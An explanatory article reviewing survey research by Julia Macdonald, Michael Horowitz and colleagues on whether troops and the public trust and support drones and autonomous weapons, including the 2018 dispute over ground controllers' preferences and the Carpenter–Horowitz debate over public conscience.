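# Julia Macdonald and Michael Horowitz on Trust in Drones and Autonomous Weapons

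## The two researchers and what their surveys measure

Julia Macdonald and Michael Horowitz are political scientists who study new military technology and whether people accept it. Macdonald, mostly with Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, has surveyed American soldiers and the American public about drones, which are aircraft that people fly from a distance, also called "unmanned" or "remotely piloted" aircraft in the studies. Her main question is whether people would rather have a drone or a crewed aircraft, with its pilot on board, carry out an air strike. Horowitz has run survey experiments on what makes the public more or less willing to accept autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets themselves once a person has activated them.

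Macdonald and Horowitz have also written two papers together on public attitudes to AI and autonomous technology, with Schneider and Lauren Kahn, a frequent collaborator of Horowitz's. Because some of their work is shared, agreement between them should count for less than agreement between researchers who haven't worked together.

### Backgrounds

Macdonald heads the research and engagement work of the Asia New Zealand Foundation and is also a research professor at the University of Denver's Korbel School of International Studies. According to her Victoria University of Wellington profile, she studies nuclear politics, new military technologies, and American military strategy and effectiveness. She earned her doctorate at George Washington University and became an assistant professor at Denver in 2017. From 2020 to 2024 she worked for New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet,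 where she led work on the country's first National Security Strategy. Earlier she spent a year as a postdoctoral fellow at Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs institute, which Horowitz now directs. The Hoover Institution reported that Horowitz moderated the launch event for *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, her 2025 book with Schneider on the origins of the American drone arsenal.

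Horowitz became known for *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), a book about why some armed forces adopt new technologies and tactics while others fail to. According to his CV at the University of Pennsylvania, he served in the Department of Defense from April 2022 to August 2024. He directed its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office and was Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Force Development and Emerging Capabilities. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, lists both posts in its 2026 *Michael Horowitz Bio*.

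During his time there the Pentagon revised its policy on autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive lists the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, where Horowitz worked, as its originator, and Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, as the official who approved it. It does not name Horowitz, but he presented the new version to reporters, calling it "not a major policy change", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. A year later, still in office, he explained the revision at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and spoke throughout of what "we" wanted. In the transcript, *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), he calls the revision mostly a matter of good governance, since outsiders suspected the Pentagon of building killer robots in the basement and some insiders wrongly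 believed that the old directive banned autonomous weapons. He therefore had a part in the revision and defended it in public, but neither account shows which changes were his.

Horowitz's best-known experiment on autonomous weapons came out six years before he took that job. By the time it came out, he had already held a fellowship in the same policy office, according to his Perry World House biography.

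The main studies are these:

- **2014 to early 2015:** Macdonald and Schneider survey about 450 ground controllers, the troops who direct air strikes from the ground. They discuss the results in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2017 and again in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (2018).
- **November 2015:** Schneider and Macdonald survey 2,148 American adults about drone strikes and crewed strikes. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, publishes the results as *U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* (2016).
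- **February 2016:** Horowitz publishes *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*.
- **2018 and 2020:** Horowitz, Kahn, Macdonald and Schneider run the joint surveys behind *COVID-19 and Public Support for Autonomous Technologies* (2022) and *Adopting AI*.
- **2024:** Horowitz and Kahn publish *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, on the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. Horowitz also has a paper with Sarah Maxey under review, *Morally Opposed?*, on public attitudes to new military technologies.

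### Drones and autonomous weapons

The MQ-9 Reaper is a large armed drone. A crew at a ground station flies it, watches through its cameras and decides when to fire. In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Horowitz (2016) asks readers to picture a second Reaper that looks the same from outside. After a person activates it, its software searches for particular people or groups and fires missiles at them. This imagined Reaper is an autonomous weapon because its software, rather than a crew, picks the target.

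The Pentagon's directive makes the same distinction. It defines a remotely operated platform as one under the active control of an operator who is not physically on it, and an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The weapon is still autonomous if a supervisor can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon falls between the two and attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen. A missile sent after a particular formation of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself for the whole flight. A missile released to look for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model does not count as a specific group.

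A few autonomous weapons have existed for years. Horowitz points to the Israeli Harpy, which loiters in the air until it detects a certain type of radar and then destroys it, and to ships' anti-missile guns, which have an automatic mode for attacks too large for a human operator to handle. He also admits that the boundary is unclear, because if homing munitions "select" their targets, autonomous weapons date back to the Second World War. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, starts from the complaint that no one can agree on what the term means. An aircraft may also become autonomous during a flight. At the CSIS event, the host, Gregory Allen, said that a remotely piloted system is either useless or autonomous once an enemy jams its radio link, and Horowitz agreed.

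Most of Macdonald's evidence concerns drones and most of Horowitz's concerns autonomous weapons, so their findings can differ without contradicting each other. A soldier who dislikes drones may doubt the camera, the radio link or the crew operating the aircraft from thousands of miles away. Someone who dislikes autonomous weapons may object because no person is making the decision. The age of the evidence is a further complication, because the drones people had in mind in 2015 were Predators and Reapers. A Hoover Institution article on Schneider's research describes that picture of drone warfare as out of date now that cheap quadcopters do so much of the fighting.

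### How a survey experiment works

In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different wordings and compare their answers. Suppose 1,000 people take a survey about a robot that clears landmines. A computer assigns 500 to read only that the army wants to buy the robot. The other 500 also read that soldiers now do this work by hand and that some die doing it. Everyone then answers the same question about whether the army should buy the robot. In the first group, 50 percent say yes, compared with 62 percent in the second.

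Because chance decided who read which version, the two groups should have about the same mix of ages, party loyalties and feelings about robots. With 500 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about six points only one time in twenty. The gap here is twelve points, so the extra sentence very probably changed some minds.

In one scenario in Schneider and Macdonald's 2015 survey, some respondents read that the enemy had no air defences and could not threaten American pilots, while others read that it had advanced missiles and top-of-the-line fighters. Both groups then chose between a drone strike, a crewed strike, a strike by either, and no strike. These options improve on ordinary polls. The Pew Research Center found in 2015 that 58 percent of adults approved of drone strikes on extremists, but it did not offer them any other aircraft, so some may simply have approved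 of air strikes in general.

In his experiment, Horowitz told some respondents that autonomous weapons would be more effective than other weapons and told others that they would not be, but he told no one that they would be less effective. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, defends this choice on the grounds that the political scientist Charli Carpenter had already found widespread opposition and he wanted to see how firm it was. That seems fair, but it means that his experiment tested mainly what might raise support. He also concedes that most people know little about the subject, so a survey may be recording opinions that people had barely formed before being asked. A large effect of wording could then show that people are persuadable, or only that they had not yet thought about the subject.

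Who answers matters as much as what they read. The three kinds of sample in these studies support different conclusions:

- A **representative sample** matches the population on traits such as age, sex and region. It can estimate what share of the whole public holds a view, within a margin of error. The 2,148 Americans of 2015 were such a sample, recruited online.
- A **convenience sample** consists of whoever is easy to reach. It can show that one wording draws more support than another, because the comparison is between random groups within the sample. It is a poor guide to the level of support in the country. Horowitz used one in his 2016 article, and took some comfort from the fact that his respondents, before any persuasion, were about as opposed as Carpenter's.
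- A **snowball sample** grows as participants pass the survey on to people they know. Researchers use it for small groups that keep no public membership list, and Macdonald and Schneider used it for the ground controllers. It can reveal what such people think and why. But friends tend to resemble each other, so its percentages may not hold for the whole profession.

### Confidence, trust and support

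Macdonald and Schneider define *confidence* as the belief that an aircraft can effectively complete a mission, and *trust* as the willingness to use it for that mission. In everyday speech, trusting a machine means believing that it works, which is closer to their definition of confidence. *Support*, which is separate from both, is a person's stated approval of developing or using a technology, and may involve no risk or sacrifice for that person.

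An imaginary sergeant thinks a drone would hit the right building nine times in ten, so he has confidence in it. But his own platoon is in the house next door, so he asks for a crewed jet and waits ten minutes longer for it. He does not trust the drone, at least not for this job. Back home he tells a pollster that the army should buy more drones because they keep pilots out of danger, and the pollster records him as a supporter. He can hold all three views honestly and without contradiction. Conversely, a voter may be sure that an autonomous weapon would work perfectly and oppose it for that very reason.

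Horowitz's experiments mostly measure support, whereas Macdonald's study of ground controllers asked which aircraft they would choose. The two sets of percentages are therefore not comparable, even where both researchers write of "trust". Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, measured public support for using force separately from trust, which they divided into trust in a system's reliability and the kind of trust one has in a person. When Horowitz told CSIS that the armed forces need "trust and confidence" in their systems, he seems to have meant mainly that the systems must work, which is closer to what Macdonald calls confidence.

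What people tell a researcher can also differ from what they do. Macdonald and Schneider define trust as willingness to use. Two critics argued in War on the Rocks that, by this definition, the constant requests for armed drones during the battle for the Syrian city of Raqqa are evidence of trust, whatever an earlier survey found.

### Whose distrust could matter

Three groups could hold a new weapon back: the voters who permit it, the officials who buy it and the troops who use it.

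Voters rarely decide on a weapon directly, but they can make it politically easier or harder to adopt. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, from advice on non-lethal tasks to killing without human control. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Opposition to it did not extend to military AI in general, so any limit voters impose may be narrow.

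Officials have more direct power. Under the 2023 directive, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and a similar group of three had to approve them again before the forces received them. Some defensive systems were exempt, and the deputy secretary could waive the review in urgent cases. Officials may also fail to buy something for reasons other than distrust. The Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command, for example, is meant to deal with a purchasing system that cannot keep up with the technology (Oliverio 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). These surveys reveal less about officials than about any other group. The American officials whom Horowitz and Kahn questioned about AI in a 2021 paper were local officials, who do not buy weapons for the military.

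Troops can leave a weapon unused even after everyone else has agreed to it. Macdonald and Schneider call this kind of obstacle a "human-side" barrier. They studied why ground controllers preferred one aircraft to another and took no position on whether the controllers were right.

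## Why ground troops preferred crewed aircraft to drones

Macdonald and Schneider surveyed ground controllers, who arrange close air support, meaning air strikes near friendly troops. Some were joint terminal attack controllers, who talk to the aircrew by radio and clear them to attack. Others were joint fires observers, who help find and describe targets but can't give that clearance. A mistake in either role can kill the troops the strike was meant to protect.

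About 450 respondents from all the services said which aircraft they would want in hypothetical missions with different levels of danger. *Security Studies* published the full study in 2019 as *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*, but the main public argument about it was in 2018, over a shorter version in *Foreign Affairs*.

### What the controllers wanted and why

The preference for crewed aircraft was strongest when the enemy was close and a strike might easily hit friendly troops. Almost 90 percent chose crewed aircraft for those missions, according to a passage of the *Foreign Affairs* article quoted in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018). When the aircrew and the ground troops both faced high risk, 63 percent still did, a result that Askonas and Howard (2018) quote and criticize in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*. The two scenarios may have differed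 in other ways, but the gap suggests that some controllers took the pilot's life into account.

Ground troops preferred crewed aircraft partly because a drone's camera gives its crew a sharp but narrow picture, like the view through a soda straw, whereas a pilot overhead can look around. Controllers also had doubts about drone crews, whom some described as coffee-drinking gamers with no emotional tie to the troops below. A crewed aircraft gave controllers a "warm fuzzy" feeling, and they wanted pilots with "skin in the game", meaning pilots who shared some of the danger. Most controllers knew that a person was flying the drone, and some knew the pilots personally, so ignorance of how drones are flown doesn't fully explain their preference.

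In interviews, Macdonald and Schneider also asked controllers to choose between ten remotely piloted A-10s, attack jets built to support ground troops, and one A-10 with a pilot in it. The controllers chose the crewed jet. Askonas and Howard object that the question plays on affection for the A-10, and compare it to asking a cavalryman in 1913 whether he would like ten horseless carriages or one horse. But both options were A-10s, so affection for the aircraft can't by itself explain the choice. The choice doesn't show whether controllers wanted a pilot who shared their danger or just one who could see properly, because the crew of a remotely piloted A-10 would be watching through a camera.

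### Does experience build trust?

Askonas and Howard thought inexperience was the most likely explanation. They argued that few controllers outside special operations had often worked with armed drones, and that the Marines had none of their own to train with. If so, the survey answers mostly reflected stereotypes that would fade with practice.

In their reply, Macdonald and Schneider published some of their data on whether experience affected controllers' preferences. Neither service in Iraq or Afghanistan nor having directed an armed drone in combat made a significant difference to which aircraft a controller preferred. The average respondent had worked with drones on only 20 percent of missions. Those above the average were slightly more favourable to drones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .308). If experience made no difference, chance would produce a gap at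 least this large about three times in ten, and researchers usually require fewer than one in twenty.

Personal contact looked like a more promising explanation. Controllers had met the crew face to face before 12 percent of their missions with crewed aircraft and 6 percent of those with drones. They had talked by phone before 30 percent of missions with crewed aircraft and 13 percent of those with drones. Controllers who had more contact than average with drone crews were twice as likely to prefer drones and twice as likely to have no preference, but the result was still not statistically significant by the usual threshold (p = .1146).

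This does not show that experience has no effect. In a hypothetical survey of 450 controllers, 360 rarely speak to drone crews, and 5 percent of them prefer drones. The other 90 speak to drone crews often, and 10 percent of them prefer drones. Only 27 people in the whole survey prefer drones, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide about seven times in a hundred. A researcher would therefore report no significant difference, even if contact had doubled the preference.

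The results don't establish that experience helps, either. Macdonald and Schneider tried several measures, so a promising result could have appeared by chance. Drone missions were not assigned at random, and controllers who already liked drones may have asked for them more often. The sample also includes special operations controllers, who have the most drone experience, but Macdonald and Schneider avoided asking who they were for security reasons. The study therefore leaves the question open, though its results slightly favor the critics' view.

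### The dispute of 2018

Among the critics, Howard had directed both drones and crewed aircraft as a controller in Iraq, and most of the nine military authors who joined the argument in April 2018 had flown drones or worked with them. Their experience is useful, but drone crews also have an obvious stake in the argument.

Askonas and Howard disputed the idea that a crew far from the battlefield cares less. They wrote that drone pilots suffer post-traumatic stress and depression at least as often as other pilots. One controller had said that frightened aircrews don't come when called. Askonas and Howard argued that, by that logic, drone crews should be more dependable, because they have no reason to fear for their own safety. They added that insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had never shot down a fixed-wing aircraft on a close air support mission, so few controllers could have seen a jet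 pilot take the kind of risk the survey described. On friendly fire, they counted one documented drone strike on American troops in those wars and dozens by crewed aircraft, but conceded that there were more crewed aircraft and so more chances for mistakes.

Macdonald and Schneider didn't deny that drone crews were committed. They replied that their study had a limited aim and took no position on whether controllers were right. This defends the survey well, but is a weaker defence of the *Foreign Affairs* article, which had gone on to urge policymakers to reconsider their "apparent commitment to an unmanned future". If controllers were wrong about drones, the obvious remedy would be to train them with drones more often, as Askonas and Howard recommended. Macdonald and Schneider denied ever proposing that pilots risk their lives to comfort troops. By then, their own suggestions had moved closer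 to those of their critics, and included using drones more in ground exercises and basing drone pilots nearer the front.

The *Foreign Affairs* article also said that better drones would not solve the problem. Paul Scharre disagreed in CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), arguing that better drones could solve much of it and that troops would learn to trust them. He accepted that the soda-straw view was a real handicap and that there was no easy way to send a remote pilot everything a pilot in a cockpit can take in, but he thought this was a reason to improve the drones.

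The survey can't settle that disagreement. As Anderson and colleagues point out, the only armed drones respondents could have had in mind were the Predator and two aircraft derived from it, so their answers don't separate the faults of remote control from the faults of one design. Crew training was also a problem. By the same critics' figures, Air Force Predators had received less than 4 percent as much training time per flight hour as fighters since 2001. Some of the distrust may have been sensible at the time.

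The evidence hardest to reconcile with Macdonald and Schneider's findings comes from combat. In the battle for Sirte, in Libya, more than 70 percent of Reaper strikes were "danger close", near enough to put friendly forces at significant risk of injury. Some hit targets within 25 metres of those forces. Almost 90 percent of respondents had wanted a crewed aircraft in a very similar situation. Around Manbij, in Syria, Predators and Reapers fired more than 300 Hellfire missiles and carried out about 40 percent of the coalition's air strikes.

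These strikes, like the requests from Raqqa, count as trust by Macdonald and Schneider's definition, but they don't show that controllers liked drones better. A Hellfire has a much smaller warhead than the bombs fighters usually carry, so a Reaper may have been the only aircraft that could hit a gunman in an alley without also hitting the troops beside him. Anderson and colleagues concede that a preference for traditional aircraft is "worth exploring". They also object to making people choose between the two, since controllers often used both at once. More than 1,500 times, a drone crew held a laser on the target while a fighter dropped the bomb. Much of this fighting came after the survey closed, so controllers may have changed their minds by then.

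The choice of respondents drew criticism as well. Fires observers can't clear an aircraft to attack, so their preferences matter less than those of terminal attack controllers. Roughly half of the Marines' terminal attack controllers are aircrew from crewed aircraft, and they might well favour such aircraft. This and the snowball sampling make the exact percentages doubtful, and the small differences between experienced and inexperienced controllers even more doubtful. It seems less likely that sampling alone produced a preference of almost nine to one.

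Whether the result applies to autonomous weapons depends on why the controllers objected to drones. If they objected to the crew being far away, they might distrust a weapon with no crew even more, but if they objected to a bad camera or poor training, the objection might not apply to autonomous weapons at all.

### Later surveys of soldiers and officers

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College studied the question for AI in a conjoint experiment, reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026). Each respondent rated nine imaginary AI systems in a large war against a powerful enemy. A computer mixed the systems' features at random, which makes it possible to estimate how much each feature matters. The respondents were officers at the Army and Navy war colleges, from whom the services draw their generals and admirals. The survey dates from October 2023, and an earlier account of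 it, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024), reports nearly 100 good responses.

On a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, compared with 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human. Trust fell further when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes. It rose with precision and international regulation. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering the average to 0.47 at their highest level. Trust was about the same whether the system operated on the ground, in the air or in space.

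Lushenko presents these officers as sceptics, though their average rating for even the fully autonomous systems was slightly on the trusting side of the scale's midpoint of 0.5. This looks more like conditional acceptance than the controllers' near-unanimous preference for crewed aircraft, but the two surveys asked different questions. The officers rated one system at a time and did not have to say whether they would prefer a human to do the job. They were also considering a hypothetical war, and a controller under fire might answer differently.

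When Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in university officer-training programmes, these younger respondents trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept a less accurate system, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. This greater trust isn't clearly a good thing, because a less accurate system hits more of the wrong targets.

In *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) at an Army weapons laboratory asked more than 130 soldiers more directly about autonomous weapons. Most of the soldiers were American, and many gave their views just after field exercises. Some said they would never use a lethal autonomous weapon. Others would accept one if a human supervised it or pulled the trigger, and still others would let AI identify, target and attack by itself. Soldiers were generally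 more comfortable with AI for surveillance and for finding targets. When they set a standard for telling friend from foe, they asked for at least 90 percent accuracy, and some wanted 100 percent.

Many of the soldiers' worries were about ordinary problems such as battery life, weather, breakdowns and lost connections. Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that soldiers judge the whole weapon, not just the AI in it, which fits Askonas and Howard's claim that controllers judge any aircraft by how well it performs. Before relying on a system, the soldiers wanted to try it themselves in difficult conditions or, failing that, hear from other soldiers who had. They saw these machines as tools, not teammates, and some thought they would have to stay close by and watch them carefully. The samples were small (only 88 people answered the questionnaire on lethal autonomous weapons), and the researchers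 admit that their questions didn't distinguish well enough between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous systems.

Horowitz has since studied future officers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Each cadet had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, and the cadet could change their answer. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under, with some university education, who had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022.

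Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of the rounds the researchers analysed, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer if the adviser had gone through extensive testing, but it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm. The controllers, by contrast, wanted a person in the cockpit, although no lives depended on the cadets' answers.

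The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice from the AI in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent. The cadets' figure is probably too high, because the paper seems to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should have been about 524 easy rounds with AI advice, and the paper analyses 516, nearly all of them. A cadet who answered correctly, heard the AI agree and kept that answer would then have counted as rejecting its advice. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer.

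They suggest that West Point's training in AI explains the cadets' better judgement about when to follow it. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The cadets differed from the public in many other ways, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when chatbots had become common. Knowledge and experience of AI, as the researchers measured them, didn't predict who would follow bad advice. Horowitz said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

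### Did distrust slow the buying of drones?

Little evidence suggests that the controllers' doubts limited the use of drones. Anderson and colleagues report that strikes by the Air Force's main Predator and Reaper wing grew by about 75 percent in 2015, just as Macdonald and Schneider's survey closed. Lockheed Martin had to make more Hellfires to meet demand. Marines who had fought in Afghanistan with Reapers overhead came home and argued for Reapers of their own.

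Schneider and Macdonald's *The Hand Behind Unmanned* helps explain why. It traces American purchases of unmanned weapons to senior leaders' beliefs about military revolutions and casualties, and to the identities of the armed services, none of which depends on what a controller on the ground thinks. A leader who expects a new technology to transform war has a reason to buy it early. One who thinks the country won't tolerate many American deaths has a reason to want aircraft with no pilot on board. A service that takes its identity from flying may be slower to want them.

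Together, the book and the survey suggest that leaders worried about casualties would favor aircraft that put no pilot in danger, while the controllers wanted a pilot who shared the danger.

Leaders' beliefs about military revolutions may not fully explain why they bought armed drones, because troops were also asking for them. Askonas and Howard mention numerous urgent requests from the field, and the Marines' campaign for their own Reapers grew out of combat experience. These requests also make it harder to treat the surveyed controllers' distrust as the attitude of ground troops in general.

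Distrust may matter more after a purchase, especially of software. An airman who dislikes an AI agent may be able to do the job without it, whereas a controller who dislikes Reapers will probably still use one if nothing else is overhead. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that the US Air Force's plans depend on airmen trusting AI, and that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions.

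## What raises and lowers public support

### Drones or crewed aircraft

The American public favored drones much more than the ground controllers did. In their November 2015 survey, Schneider and Macdonald let people choose a drone, a crewed aircraft, either one, or no strike. They varied one of five factors at a time: the danger to the aircrew, to friendly ground troops, or to civilians, the danger of escalation, and the target's value to national security. Each factor had a high and a low version, making ten scenarios. Respondents preferred drones to crewed aircraft in eight of them, CNAS reported.

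Danger to the aircrew had twice the effect of any other factor. When the enemy had strong air defences, 58 percent of respondents chose drones, compared with 23 percent when it had none. Without air defences, neither drones nor crewed aircraft had a clear lead.

Crewed aircraft drew more support than drones only when civilians were in danger, by 25 percent to 16. That danger also doubled the share of respondents who wanted no strike. Schneider and Macdonald suggest that respondents thought drones were either less accurate or more likely to take risky shots. The second explanation fits their other data better, because 60 percent of respondents believed that drones were both more precise than crewed aircraft and more likely to launch strikes.

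People strongly preferred drones whether the ground troops expected heavy fire or none, with no significant difference between the two. Almost nine in ten controllers, however, had wanted a crewed aircraft for strikes close to friendly forces. The wording may explain some of this contrast, because the public read that American troops would be under heavy fire but not that the bombs would land near them, which was what worried the controllers.

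What people know about drones probably explains some of their support too. More than half of the public couldn't identify the Predator as an armed drone, and a fifth thought that the F-16, a crewed fighter, was one. Two-thirds believed that drones survive better than crewed aircraft against strong defences, which CNAS calls untrue. But a person could know the facts and still choose the drone, because no pilot dies when it is shot down. Schneider and Macdonald didn't test whether correcting these mistakes changes people's choices.

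Veterans answered more like the controllers than other respondents did. When ground troops were in danger, 26 percent of veterans chose crewed aircraft, compared with 20 percent of other respondents. When civilians were in danger, 32 percent of veterans did, compared with 14 percent of others. Veterans make up less than a tenth of American adults, so probably no more than about a hundred of them read each version. With so few veterans, the six-point gap could easily be due to chance, though the eighteen-point gap is less likely to be.

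Some critics fear that drones make the public more willing to go to war. Schneider and Macdonald think their results cast doubt on this, because many people either supported a strike by any aircraft or opposed it altogether. When asked about real adversaries, such as the Islamic State, respondents preferred drones to crewed aircraft by an average of 15 points, but most didn't distinguish between the two. Doubts about whether a strike was legal made people more likely to reject it but hardly changed which aircraft they preferred.

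When pilots would have been in serious danger, about as many people supported a strike as when pilots would have been safe, but many of them switched to drones. Some might have chosen no strike if drones hadn't been an option. Schneider and Macdonald's survey can't show whether they would have, because it didn't include a version without drones.

### Carpenter's poll and Horowitz's experiment

Surveys on autonomous weapons began with the more basic question of whether people would accept them at all. In 2013 Charli Carpenter of the University of Massachusetts Amherst added questions to a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the population. She reported on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that 55 percent opposed the weapons, including nearly 40 percent of the whole sample who opposed them "strongly". 26 percent were in favour and 18 percent weren't sure. Opposition was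 highest among active-duty troops.

Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers. Many who weren't sure leaned towards caution. Supporters most often said the weapons would protect American troops, and few mentioned foreign civilians, according to an analysis of the answers on Good Authority, another political science site. Opponents more often gave moral reasons.

Horowitz tested how arguments for the weapons would affect this opposition. Among respondents who answered a question much like Carpenter's without reading any argument, 48 percent were opposed, 38 percent in favour and 15 percent unsure. The others first read about the weapons' effectiveness or the protection of American troops, and support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

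It is less clear how far support rose. In the argument that followed, Carpenter wrote that the favourable descriptions made people "somewhat less averse", while Horowitz wrote of significantly more support, and neither gave a figure for each version. Carpenter did point out that 50 percent remained opposed even when the weapons were assumed to be both necessary and effective. That is slightly more than the 48 percent who opposed them when given no argument, so the two figures probably come from different questions.

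According to The Colgate Maroon-News, Horowitz said in a later lecture that moral qualms "go away" when people hear that America's adversaries are already developing the technology. That claim is too strong if half of respondents stayed opposed under favourable conditions. In 2016 he concluded, more carefully, that opposition is "contextual".

### The dispute over public conscience

The poll and the experiment mattered to lawyers because of the Martens Clause, which first appeared in the 1899 Hague Convention and reappears in the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions. The clause requires states to respect the "dictates of public conscience" even where no treaty covers a particular weapon. Human Rights Watch cited the clause in 2012 when calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. The argument is that if most people find killing by machine abhorrent, states have a reason to prohibit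 it even before a specific rule exists. Lawyers disagree about what the clause requires and whether a poll can measure public conscience.

Carpenter ran her poll to see whether the revulsion was real. Horowitz concluded from his experiment that it was "too early" to say that public opposition meant the weapons breached the clause. Carpenter made three objections on Duck of Minerva in 2016.

She objected first to leading questions. Researchers can get almost any answer by supplying the right premise, she argued, so people's unprompted answers are the best guide to what they think. Horowitz replied that most people will form their views on autonomous weapons by listening to politicians and campaigners. An unprompted poll records a first reaction, and may also mix dislike of autonomy with dislike of weapons in general. This is a reasonable defence of survey experiments, but Horowitz's respondents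 heard only one side, while people in a real debate hear both.

Carpenter also complained that none of the study's scenarios had the weapons malfunctioning or killing civilians, though her own respondents had raised such fears. Horowitz strongly suspected that describing the weapons as worse than the alternatives would increase opposition. They therefore agreed that unfavorable information would probably lower support, and disagreed mainly about whether leaving it out had biased the study.

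Her last objection was that the experiment measured usefulness instead of conscience. Some people will support torture if a survey tells them it works and a bomb is about to go off, but this doesn't show that they have no moral objection to torture. She later wrote that Horowitz had asked people to turn off their consciences long enough to answer. In a longer version of his reply, Horowitz argued that the clause doesn't restrict public conscience to beliefs that ignore consequences, and that weighing costs and benefits can be a way of making a moral judgement.

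Horowitz has the stronger argument on this last point. Someone who opposes a new vaccine and then accepts it on learning that it saves children is still making a moral judgement, and soldiers' lives matter morally too. But Carpenter is right that a moral judgement should be based on all the important consequences, and the respondents learned only about those that favoured the weapons.

The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that a poll of people who have barely thought about autonomous weapons can't show how they would judge them after hearing the arguments. It doesn't show that public conscience permits the weapons, and if opinion is this easy to change, it is too early to say that the weapons would satisfy the clause. Both studies also covered only Americans, who are a small part of the world's public.

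### Moral conviction and outcomes

Horowitz and Sarah Maxey later studied the moral objections directly in *Morally opposed*, published in the 2026 volume of *Conflict Management and Peace Science*. The paper draws on two rounds of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. They think how stable a person's attitude is likely to be depends on whether the person holds it as a moral conviction, and on whether the person is concerned with the nature of the weapon or with the results of using it.

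Those two distinctions produce four kinds of reasoning. An earlier draft, Horowitz and Maxey (2020), in *Morally Opposed*, gave them names, which seem to fit the published scheme like this:

| | Concerned with the weapon itself | Concerned with results |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral conviction** | Moral instinct | Moral outcome |
| **No moral conviction** | Technology sceptic | Operational outcome |

A person with a *moral instinct* against autonomous weapons thinks a machine should never decide to kill, even if it never hit a civilian. Someone who reasons from *moral outcomes* may object just as strongly, but they object because they expect innocent people to die, and evidence that fewer would die could change their mind. Someone who reasons from *operational outcomes* judges the weapon by whether it accomplishes the mission. A *technology sceptic* distrusts the machine but doesn't see this as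 a moral issue.

Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common, that opponents' reasons varied, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. These findings partly support Carpenter, because they make it harder to attribute opposition to mere unfamiliarity. But they also undermine the assumption that moral objections are always fixed.

Respondents in the 2016 experiment who stayed opposed after reading that the weapons would protect troops might have objected to machines killing people whatever the circumstances, or they might have been worried about civilians, whom the scenario didn't mention. The results don't show which reason a respondent had, although those worried about civilians might be persuadable.

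Jungherr and colleagues measured the first kind of objection in their nine-country survey by asking whether it was wrong in principle for machines to make life-and-death decisions. People who thought so were less likely to support fully autonomous lethal force, but this belief only weakly predicted their views on other military uses of AI. Across all six uses, the best predictor of support was thinking that AI in general is beneficial, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. These are correlations, so they don't show that persuading someone of the benefits of AI would make them accept its use in war.

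### What happens when civilians are at risk

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), three researchers in Prague, ran the experiment that Carpenter's criticism seemed to call for. In *Algorithmic Aversion*, they told 999 Americans about a UN-backed force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. The force's commander had found a suspected training camp in a village and could attack it with a remotely piloted drone or an autonomous one. Either might mistake civilians for insurgents.

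Only 7 percent of respondents who were given no information about which drone made more mistakes preferred the autonomous one. The other groups read that the risk of a mistake was equal, somewhat higher for the piloted drone, or much higher for the piloted drone. The paper reports the changes as odds ratios, so the percentages that follow are approximate conversions. Equal risk doubled the odds of preferring the autonomous drone, raising support to about 13 percent. A somewhat higher risk for the piloted drone multiplied the odds by another 10.24, raising support to about 61 percent. A much higher risk raised it only to about 66 percent, and this last increase was not statistically significant.

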